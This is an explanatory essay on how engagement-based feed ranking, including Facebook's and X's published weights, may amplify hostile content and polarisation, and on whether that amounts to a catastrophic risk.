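# Engagement-driven ranking and the division of society: how it could polarise people, and whether the result is a catastrophic risk

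## The argument and the terms it needs

Social media platforms, video sites and many news apps use recommender systems, which are software that selects items from a large pool and orders them for each person, usually with the help of machine-learned predictions. Most of the big platforms use engagement-based ranking. The software estimates how likely the user is to click, like, reply, share or keep watching, and puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. Engagement means this recorded behaviour. Critics argue that this ranking favours hostile posts, turns people against each other and in time damages whole societies. Some AI safety researchers add that the damage could amount to a catastrophe, and that better AI will make it worse.

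### A chain of six claims

The Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good for Democracy* briefly describes how ranking could lead to democratic breakdown. If politics becomes too divisive, the social contract under a democracy can falter, and internal warfare may follow. The same passage includes the caveat that this account is "heavily simplified". The full argument needs five claims, and the AI safety version needs one more.

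1. Platforms rank feeds by predicted engagement.
2. Hostile content draws engagement, so the ranking lifts it.
3. Repeated ranking changes readers, authors and networks: what people feel, what they post and whom they follow.
4. These individual changes add up to a more divided society.
5. Severe division causes large-scale harm, such as the collapse of a democracy, political violence or a failure to cooperate in an emergency.
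6. More capable AI strengthens the chain.

Any of these claims can be true while others are false. A platform might rank by predicted engagement and find that its users mostly engage with recipes and football. Hostile posts might fill the feed without changing readers, because the people who click on them were already hostile. Readers might change too little for the effect to be noticeable in a country of 300 million. A bitterly divided society might keep functioning, if poorly, for decades. Division might also be as dangerous as critics fear but owe little to feeds, in which case the remedy would lie with electoral law or party leaders.

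The full route from ranking to large-scale harm requires all of the first five claims to be true. If someone gives each claim, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, then they should give the full route about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This calculation leaves out the claim about more capable AI because that claim concerns how fast the other effects grow.

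Writers doubt different steps of the argument. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society* (2023) argues that recommenders that seek solely to maximise engagement "necessarily" overexpose users to negative content and fragment opinion online. This claim covers only systems with no other goal. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes engagement prediction as the core logic of nearly every large platform's ranking, but adds that it may be only a small fraction of the code, because developers know its limits and build in other considerations. Stray (2021), in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, doubted the step from individuals to nations, judging that algorithm-driven social media did not seem to be a primary driver of polarisation at the country level. He still wanted platforms to monitor polarisation, because feeds could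 be a useful place to intervene in an already divided society.

### Three kinds of polarisation

Ideological polarisation is growing distance between the policy views of political groups. In the United States, for example, right-leaning people were less uniformly opposed to abortion in the late 1980s, and the two sides have since moved apart. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) measured this distance without party labels, using an algorithm that sorted more than 35,000 American survey responses into two clusters by content alone. According to the University of Cambridge's *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards*, division on the issues grew by 64% between 1988 and 2024, with nearly all of the increase after 2008. Most of the movement came from the left, which became 31.5% more socially liberal while the right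 became 2.8% more conservative. Across 57 countries, the team found no clear evidence of a worldwide rise.

Affective polarisation is growing dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, whatever their policy views. The classic example is unhappiness at a son or daughter marrying a supporter of the other party. In 1960, only 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats told interviewers they would be displeased by such a marriage. In 2010, 49% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats said they would be somewhat or very unhappy about it. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012) compared these surveys in *Affect, Not Ideology*, the paper that made the concept standard. They conceded that the questions differ in wording and that the recent surveys ran online, so the real change may be somewhat smaller. They also found only a modest association between partisans' policy preferences and their feelings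 about the other party, which is why they measured dislike separately.

The usual instrument is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which 50 means neither. Respondents rate both parties and the researcher subtracts. Someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 75 − 25 = 50, and the average gap across all partisans is the figure for the country. The University of Arizona's *Affective Polarization* traces the American numbers through the American National Election Studies, the main academic survey of US voters:

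| Year | Own party | Other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 70.7 | 48.0 | 22.7 |
| 2024 | 70.1 | 20.6 | 49.5 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from colder ratings of the other party. The increase averages just under 0.6 degrees a year. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) use the same rate in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* as a benchmark for what a redesigned feed can achieve.

The gap needs careful reading, because a respondent who answers 95 and 45 also scores 50, yet she is barely cool towards her opponents. For this sort of reason *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), an experiment with chatbots, takes warmth towards the other side as its main measure and reports the gap second (53.4 for Democrats and 45.1 for Republicans before the conversations). The gap also depends on the wording of the question. In 1980 the survey asked about both the parties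 and their supporters, and Iyengar and colleagues report a gap of 25.4 for the parties and 19.0 for the supporters. The way the survey is conducted matters too. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) separates live interviews from questionnaires that people fill in alone, where ratings of the other party are 6 to 8 points lower. In live interviews, the rating has fallen from 48 in 1978 to 26. That is still a large drop, but smaller than the one in the table, which appears to pool the two methods.

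A cold rating does not amount to hatred either. The question asks about favourable and unfavourable feelings, and many respondents probably have party leaders in mind rather than their neighbours. The political scientist Morris Fiorina doubts his colleagues' descriptions of American feeling as "poisonous", since so many voters are still willing to leave their houses on Election Day. Attachment to one's own party is also distinct from hostility to the other. Bankert and Zingher (2026), in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds*, note that scholars increasingly recognise that strong partisanship does not inevitably produce such hostility.

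Pernicious polarisation is the division of a whole society into two hostile camps that see each other as a threat. *Polarization and the Global Crisis of Democracy* (McCoy, Rahman and Somer, 2018) describes how it comes about. A society normally contains many differences, such as those of religion, region and class, that cut across one another. When they line up along a single dimension, people begin to see politics as "Us" versus "Them". McCoy told Berman (2024), in the interview *There Are Very Few Democracies That Are as Polarized as We Are*, that the tipping point comes when each camp sees the other as an existential threat to its way of life or to the nation. From then on, voters and politicians will give up parts of democracy to keep the other side out of power.

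*What Happens When Democracies Become Perniciously Polarized* (McCoy and Press, 2022) lists Turkey between 2002 and 2013 as one of its cases. It uses scores from the research project Varieties of Democracy, whose country experts rate each society from 0 to 4 on how far political differences spoil friendly contact in families, associations and workplaces. McCoy and Press count a score of 3.0 or more as pernicious. Turkey was a democracy when it reached that level in 2002. Its leaders energised their supporters by sowing division, while claiming that they had to curtail democracy to overcome their opponents' resistance. By 2013 the project classed Turkey as an electoral autocracy, where several parties compete but elections are not free and fair. McCoy and Press do not claim that the polarisation caused the decline.

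The claim about large-scale harm mostly concerns pernicious polarisation, which experts judge at the level of a whole society. Experiments on feeds instead measure survey attitudes such as the thermometer gap. It would take further evidence to show that a feed which moves this gap by a degree or two also pushes a country towards Turkey's path.

### Why disagreement is not the harm

Few of the people who worry about feeds object to political conflict itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri distinguish constructive conflict, which is about issues, from destructive conflict between camps that dislike and demonise each other. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who sees democracy as turning enemies into adversaries who fight for their position but recognise the other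 side's right to do the same. Two neighbours who argue about rent control at every monthly town meeting, but accept the vote, are adversaries. Destructive conflict also tends to outlast its cause, because each side comes to expect the worst of the other and acts accordingly. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) propose ranking that rewards understanding across divides, and they too say that they do not want to make everyone believe the same things.

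Kreiss and McGregor (2023) go much further in *A review and provocation*, arguing that groups that fight for equality often cause polarisation because they threaten the status of dominant groups. The American civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter both provoked a fierce backlash, and a researcher who looked only at social cohesion would have to count that against them. On this view, polarisation may be "a necessary outgrowth of efforts to achieve democracy". Kreiss and McGregor accept, however, that polarisation becomes a problem when it is extreme enough to destroy the legitimacy of opponents, the tolerance that democratic coexistence depends on, or the belief that the other side will keep holding free elections.

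That limit is close to McCoy's tipping point, and it describes the harm better than any widening of the gap in feeling-thermometer ratings. Some cooling towards the other party may even be reasonable. As Good Authority points out, American parties have offered increasingly different visions for the country, and we would expect voters to notice. A wider gap is therefore a warning sign, but its seriousness depends on what comes with it.

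### Where the worry came from

Recommender systems are older than social media. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* dates them to the mid-1990s, when GroupLens asked readers of Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, to rate posts and predicted what else they would rate highly. While those early systems relied on what people said they liked, engagement-based ranking relies mainly on how they behave.

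The activist Eli Pariser first popularised the political worry in 2011 with his book *The Filter Bubble*. He feared that personalisation would surround people with information they agreed with and hide the rest. Through the 2010s, "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" dominated the discussion, and the obvious remedy was to show people more from the other side. The evidence is mostly against the idea that filter bubbles drive polarisation. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri conclude that they probably don't, at least for most users, and note that social media has broadened the range of information most people see. Stray had already warned in 2021 that exposure to opposing views can worsen polarisation under some conditions.

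The engagement argument relies on almost the opposite mechanism, in which the feed shows people plenty of content from the other side, selected for whatever provokes a reaction. The weakness of the filter-bubble theory therefore does not refute the engagement argument, though people often use the same name for both.

Interest in the subject also came from AI safety. In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* proposed work on recommender systems to the effective altruism movement, which looks for the problems where money and work do the most good. They wrote that the big recommenders optimise clicks and time spent, which are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They estimated that people spend 100 million person-years with such systems every year, and that if better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would be a million years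 of healthy life annually. They acknowledged that these figures were shaky, but their main argument was that work on recommenders would be good practice for aligning artificial general intelligence, that is, for getting AI with broadly human abilities to pursue what people actually want.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that he was unconvinced there was a major problem with recommenders, and that without a clear problem nobody could tell whether a given change would help or hurt. In October 2021 a note was added to the post acknowledging that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender said he did not know what "aligned" meant here or how anyone would measure it, since people ask for uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows.

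The example still became popular. Within a year, *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* suggested that an aligned recommender could steer donors towards more effective charities. Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, argued that a system rewarded for clicks may learn to make its users more predictable. The example appeals to AI safety researchers because a powerful system pursues an easily measured target in place of a goal that is hard to measure, and the result affects billions of people. The lesson about targets would hold even if feeds had never polarised anyone, so the example's popularity is not evidence that they have.

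Later work focused on division itself. Russell's institute led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative feeds on thousands of Americans around the 2024 election. Ovadya and Thorburn linked division to global risk, arguing that climate change, pandemics and transformative AI will probably all require a great deal of cooperation, which destructive conflict could make extremely difficult.

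## How a feed is ranked by predicted engagement

The claim that platforms rank feeds by predicted engagement is the best documented of the six. Leaked Facebook files and code published by X show that both companies multiply the predicted chance of each user action by a weight that engineers have chosen. A small change to the weights can put quite different posts at the top.

### From thousands of posts to one screen

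X has published the most detailed information about how its feed is ranked. In August 2026 it released much of the code behind "For You", the feed that users see when they open the app. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post, traces a single request through that code. The software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts by accounts the user follows. The rest come mostly from accounts the user doesn't follow, and a model picks them by comparing a numerical profile of the user with numerical profiles of posts. This first selection has to be quick because running the full engagement prediction on every post on the platform would take far too long.

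A ranking model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate post, including how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will look at it. Narayanan explains in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that most platforms base such estimates on how similar users treated similar posts. Two users count as similar mainly when they have engaged with the same things. Age, language and location help with new users but soon matter little, because the record of behaviour grows so fast. By his calculation, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day leaves more than half a million records in four years.

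Predictions of engagement are rough. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Narayanan thinks the systems are powerful mainly in the aggregate, where they are good at finding posts that appeal to very many people or to a particular niche.

X combines the predictions into a single score, then adjusts it. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. X also holds back posts that are too similar to each other.

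X takes the 50 highest-ranked posts and checks whether it may show them. These checks can remove a post or put a warning in front of it, and X runs 26 more of them on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow than on posts from accounts the user follows. The user receives 35 posts, and the other 15 are spares in case some fail the checks. Before displaying the feed, X inserts ads and may reorder posts so that the ads appear only beside suitable ones.

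The user's response to the feed becomes training data for later predictions. People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a click on the first post partly reflects its position. Engineers have to separate that effect from the user's taste.

### The score

In its simplest form, the calculation in the middle of this process is a weighted sum:

score(u, p) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, p)

Here u is the user, p is the post, and a is an action the platform counts, such as a like or a reply. P(a | u, p) is the predicted probability that the user will take that action on seeing the post, and wₐ is the action's weight.

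Suppose a platform counts only likes and replies and has two posts to rank for one user. Post A is local news and post B is an attack on a political party.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if both weights are 1 | Score if a reply has weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.175 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

With equal weights, the local news scores slightly higher than the attack. With a weight of 15 on replies, the attack scores much higher, although the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips at a reply weight w of about 1.4, where 0.10 + 0.005w = 0.05 + 0.04w.

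Replies are rare, so a large weight on them does not prove that a company wants arguments. Ziv Epstein, who studied X's feed, puts them at under 7% of interactions on the platform, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. A rare action needs a large weight to affect the ranking at all, and X gives this in its code as one reason for its weights. For post A, likes contribute more than replies even at a reply weight of 15 (0.10 against 0.075). The large weight becomes a problem with posts like B, which are unusually likely to get replies.

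The weights also apply to predictions, never to counts of what people have already done. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, X's formula multiplies the report weight of −234 by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny. The claim that one report cancels out 468 likes, which spread after the August release, is therefore wrong. It came from comparing the report weight directly with the like weight of 0.5.

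### Facebook's weights

In 2010, before Facebook ranked its feed by predicted engagement, it used a formula called EdgeRank. Engineers set by hand how much each type of item counted (photos more than text, for example). The formula also included the item's age and the user's closeness to the person who posted it. Machine learning later replaced most of the hand-set weights.

In 2018 Facebook introduced a ranking formula called "meaningful social interactions", which it said would show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. Narayanan pieced the formula together from the company's own descriptions and documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. It was a weighted sum like the one above, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. Facebook would not have needed this adjustment if engagement prediction alone had favoured friends over brands. Narayanan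 interprets it as an attempt to put satisfaction that the system could not measure ahead of short-term engagement.

Facebook counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like, presumably to find posts that might go viral and promote them. In 2019 it realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Posts that provoked outrage had reached more people, and some political parties had adapted what they posted. In 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the weight for comments high. Narayanan suspects that this second change backfired too, since divisive posts reliably attract comments, but he says nobody can be sure without more internal documents.

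The Washington Post reported in 2021, based on the leaked files, that starting in 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions such as the angry face five times the weight of a like. Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero in September 2020.

The leaked files contain little from after the first half of 2020. The numbers are good evidence of how Facebook once ranked posts, but they don't show how it ranks them today.

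### X's weights

Twitter, now X, published its engagement formula in March 2023, the first major social media platform to do so, according to a second essay by Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The model predicted 15 types of engagement, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*. The company had to publish the weights separately because it stored them outside the code, where engineers could change them often. At first a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply 27 times as much, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists revised weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Social Media Today reported a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

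These numbers still circulate in advice to marketers, but they are out of date. In January 2026 X published a new system built on technology from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, as PPC Land reported. The August release added the weights, which Social Media Today listed in rounded form:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or share by direct message | 5 |
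| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| "Not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weight of a reply fell from 54 times that of a like in the first list of 2023 to 27 times in the revised list and 10 times in August 2026. In the example, post B ranks above post A when a reply has more than 1.4 times the weight of a like, so B still ranks first under the August weights, with a score of 0.225 against 0.075 for A.

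On 18 August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts designed to make people angry), because angry replies caused people to see more such posts. His remedy was to boost the reply prediction for friends' posts, and he claimed a large reduction in ragebait. Engadget's reporter still saw plenty of it and was unconvinced.

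In X's code, this boost adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the user and the author follow each other. That makes the weight four times as large, which is less than the 15-fold boost Bier described. If the user and post A's author followed each other, post A's score would double to 0.15. Post B, coming from a stranger, would lose a quarter of its score and fall to about 0.17, so the attack would still rank slightly above post A.

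Negative predictions can have a larger effect. If the model predicts that the user is 0.4 percentage points more likely to press "not interested" on post B than on post A, B loses about 0.17 points and the local news ranks higher even without the boost for friends. So a formula that rewards replies need not favour every provocative post, only those that draw replies without leading many people to press "not interested".

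The weights keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from early December 2026, a user called Mick reports weights of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". X has also begun to label posts that try to attract replies. X says these posts get no points for predicted replies, which would cut post B's August score from 0.225 to 0.025. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code.

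Published code has other limits. In 2023 Twitter withheld its trained models to protect users' privacy, so outsiders could not check which posts the formula ranked higher. X's Keith Coleman has since told TechCrunch, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, that people can now run the ranker themselves. But a post's score still doesn't show how many people will see it. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and Narayanan warned that their audience might have grown by more or less than that, because it depended on how users reacted and how the system responded to those reactions.

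### Why companies choose engagement

A platform wants advertising income and users who will still be there next year. These goals are little help to software choosing which of two posts to show someone, because nobody can trace next year's income back to that choice. Engagement can be measured within seconds for every post. People who engage are also more likely to come back and see more ads, so engagement works as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the platform's goals.

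The signals that take users the least effort to give are also the most plentiful. In 2016 YouTube researchers said that they trained their model on what people watched, even though the site had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, because there was far more viewing data. TikTok requires even less effort from its users, who only have to swipe or keep watching.

Engagement also fits the way companies test changes. In an A/B test, a platform gives a new formula to a random group of users and compares them with a control group that keeps the old one. If the first group opens the app more often, the change looks like a success. This works well for effects that appear within days, but slower effects are harder to detect because engineers make many other changes in the meantime and can rarely wait six months for a result. Facebook did run some long tests, including one in which sending more notifications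 raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

Harm to a whole society is even harder to find this way. If a new formula made national politics nastier, people in the control group would experience the change too, through the news and the people they talk to. The two groups might therefore look alike however much damage the formula did. Narayanan concludes that this method cannot measure such effects even in theory. Outside researchers who randomise individual users will face the same difficulty.

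### Where engagement and value part

A proxy fails when people can produce the measured behaviour for reasons unrelated to the goal. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Thumbnails became more misleading or sexualised, because a click counted even if the viewer left at once. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, which lowers the rank of videos that viewers quickly leave. But watch time is also an imperfect proxy, since someone can spend twenty minutes on an angry video and regret it afterwards.

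Replies are especially ambiguous. People reply to a friend's good news and to an insult, and a formula with one weight for replies counts both equally. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, says platforms misread all of this as a desire for more. He and Epstein audited X and found that the feed favoured posts at odds with users' stated values, as described in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*.

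Platforms also use signals other than engagement. Many lower the rank of posts that a classifier marks as probable hate speech. X reserves position 12 of the feed for a survey, and its "not interested" button lets users contradict what their behaviour suggests. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced two changes meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. In Mick's December reading, likes and replies still had weights in the score.

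Facebook's experience suggests that a company will limit the influence of users' judgments on ranking when they reduce engagement. In early 2021, it surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model on the answers. Posts with greater reach were more likely to be rated bad for the world, so the company used the model to rank bad posts lower. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook then deployed a weaker version.

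## Why hostile posts score well

Hostile posts rank high only if people respond to them more than to other posts, because the ranking formula contains no term for hostility. Even if people do, critics still have to show that people see more hostility with the ranking than they would without it.

### Posts about the other side

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) provided early evidence on how people respond. The researchers analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, and counted the words that referred to the other political side, such as a politician's name or a label like "left-wing". On average, each such word was associated with about 67% higher odds that people would share the post. For members of Congress, the increase was 65% to 180%. Each negative word in a news outlet's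 post was usually associated with an increase of only 5 to 8%. On Facebook, posts with words about the other side also tended to get many more angry and laughing reactions.

These are counts of names and labels, so they include posts without insults. One of the most popular posts from liberal outlets, with almost 83,000 shares, announced that President Trump had been impeached. The pattern also depends on events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* looked at partisan accounts in July 2024, when a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden ended his campaign. Hostility towards the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side predicted it better just after these events.

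Neither study can separate the effect of the ranking from the audience's own preferences. People who follow a partisan outlet may enjoy its attacks and would perhaps share them in any feed. Researchers need to compare the same person's feed with and without the ranking to find out what it adds.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement-based timeline would have shown each person. The researchers also built a chronological timeline from the ten newest tweets by accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the roughly twenty tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they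 wanted to see tweets like this one. For political tweets, they also reported the tweet's slant, whether the author was hostile to a political out-group, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely the ratings spread. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

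| Rating | Difference (s.d.) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 |
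| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the engagement timeline, 46% of political tweets expressed hostility to an out-group, compared with 38% in the chronological timeline. The ranking made political Twitter noticeably more hostile, but much of the hostility came from accounts that people had chosen to follow. The engagement timeline also showed readers more tweets from their political opponents (16% of political tweets, up from 11%), whereas a filter bubble would show them fewer.

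Readers felt more of every emotion measured when they saw the engagement timeline, including happiness, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, since a company that wants people to return should favour pleasant tweets. The language model GPT-4 also rated the tweets, with similar results, which makes it less likely that participants misread their tone.

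Milli and colleagues then tested a ranking that kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement timeline. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common, and readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly from those under engagement ranking. Giving people the political tweets they ask for might therefore strengthen echo chambers.

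That cost may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. The test had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, whereas a platform could search thousands of posts for polite ones from the other side.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit covers a single point in time. It measured how people felt about their opponents only right after they read a tweet, so we can't tell from it whether their attitudes changed for longer.

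### Replies and values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that replies are a large part of the problem. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and surveyed them on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model trained on human ratings then scored posts for the values they expressed. The researchers measured which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed, looking only at posts by accounts each person followed.

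They compared these values with the person's own by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts by accounts they followed, so people mostly follow accounts that share their outlook. The correlation with the values that the feed amplified was −0.15. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study found a similar gap between the parties, but its correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

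Participants' own behaviour may explain this. The posts they liked or reposted tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, but under the weights published in 2023 a predicted reply counted far more than a predicted like. Someone who argued with a post she disliked may therefore have caused the system to show her more such posts. If she argued with those too, her feed would have moved further from what she cared about.

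One possible reason this affects Democrats more is that they come across more posts they want to argue with, since the posts that draw the most engagement across X tend to express values closer to those of Republicans. Democrats may also be quicker to argue. Epstein mentioned both possibilities in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but said he did not want to speculate too much.

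The evidence on replies is limited. It comes from 961 interactions by 149 people, of which 6.8%, or about 65, were replies, and nobody has yet tested the feedback loop in an experiment. X has since reduced the weight of replies relative to likes, except on friends' posts, so any loop may be weaker now. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but that finding does not fit the results for likes and reposts.

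A post can clash with a user's values without being hostile. The feed favoured posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society, and it demoted posts about caring and nature. A polite post praising tradition could therefore count as a mismatch for many Democrats. This makes the audit by Milli and colleagues better evidence on hostility, while Epstein and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of how a feed could come to favour posts that its users object to.

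### What happens when the toxic posts disappear

Audits compare feeds that differ in many ways at once. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, isolated the effect of toxicity by hiding toxic content. In 2022 they recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks from about half the participants, chosen at random. It hid about one item in fifteen, covering any text that at least three in ten human raters would probably call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The platforms could not detect the hiding, so their rankings did not adapt to it.

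Participants whose extension hid toxic content spent 9% less time on Facebook and 7% less on YouTube, the opposite of what we would expect if toxic content drove people away. Their time on Twitter did not change significantly, though they opened it less often. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. Some of the lost time went to sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. The posts and comments they wrote were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

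Overall engagement fell only slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms. But a company that tests changes on millions of users would easily notice a loss of that size, and it would lose advertising income too.

A second experiment with 4,120 people looked at why toxicity holds attention. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although this took time and earned them nothing. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts again. The answers suggested that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one. The experiment found no such difference for a post that merely contained swearing, which people found more entertaining than the clean version. Curiosity can lead people to click on posts they would rather not have seen.

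Two much larger trials found no effect on engagement. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes both, each with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, where neighbours talk under their real names. The filter in the first trial cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, while a stronger filter in the second cut views of offensive posts by 95%. In both trials, people visited, read and posted as much as before, and the samples were large enough to detect effects of about 0.02 standard deviations.

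The most likely explanation is that the Nextdoor trials took little away from users. Before the first trial, about two of the roughly 330 comments they saw each month had been reported as hurtful. The second trial hid only posts with a toxicity score of 0.7 or more, while the browser extension used a threshold of 0.3. A platform can probably remove a small number of very offensive posts without losing engagement, but removing everything that is somewhat toxic seems to reduce engagement, at least on sites where such material is common.

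### How a heavier weight can favour extremes

*Ranking for Engagement*, by the economists Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), describes another way in which ranking can favour divisive posts, one that doesn't depend on anger. In their model, people look for news about a question with a true answer, such as how well a vaccine works. Both their prior views and the available news items cluster around the truth, with fewer towards the extremes.

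1. Each person clicks on an item. Most people prefer items from their own side of the question, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top.
2. After reading an item, a person may "highlight" it, which stands for a like or a share. People do this only if the item is close to their own view.
3. People with more extreme views highlight more often. In the simplest version, someone one standard deviation from the middle highlights a suitable item 39% of the time, and someone two standard deviations away does so 86% of the time.
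4. The platform gives each click a weight of 1 and each highlight an additional weight η, and ranks items by their total. The next person sees the new order.

After many rounds, the clicks on items at position y are roughly proportional to

(1 + η × h(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is how common such items are and h(y) is how many highlights they tend to attract. Suppose a moderate item has h = 0.02 and an equally common but more extreme one has h = 0.06. If highlights count for nothing (η = 0), both get the same number of clicks. At η = 10 the ratio is 1.2 to 1.6, and at η = 100 it is 3 to 7. Nobody designed the ranking to favour extremes. It does so because the most extreme readers supply most of the highlights.

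In simulations, raising the weight η from 0 to 100 increased the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8 on the model's scale. The average distance between the news people read and the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Engagement also rose, so a platform that cares only about engagement would choose a high weight. The model does not include how far this reading changes people's minds.

The result depends on the third step. If moderates highlight as often as everyone else, a heavier weight has the opposite effect, because most people are near the middle and their highlights lift items close to the truth. Germano and colleagues support their assumption with data on 10 million Facebook users. People at the two ends accounted for a disproportionate share of the political news shared, but there was no such pattern for sport and entertainment news. A heavy weight on shares may therefore be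 harmful for political news but not for sport or entertainment.

They also looked at surveys from before and after Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions in 2018. In Italy and the United States, people who relied on the internet for political news, and Facebook users in particular, became more extreme and more hostile to the other side relative to non-users. This fits the model, but people who get political news from Facebook may have been diverging from non-users for other reasons.

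Here, supporters raise the ranking of an extreme post by endorsing it. On X in 2024, according to Epstein and colleagues, opponents may have raised the ranking of posts by arguing with them. A platform that stopped counting replies would address the effect of opponents' arguments but not that of supporters' endorsements.

### Do feeds only mirror human taste?

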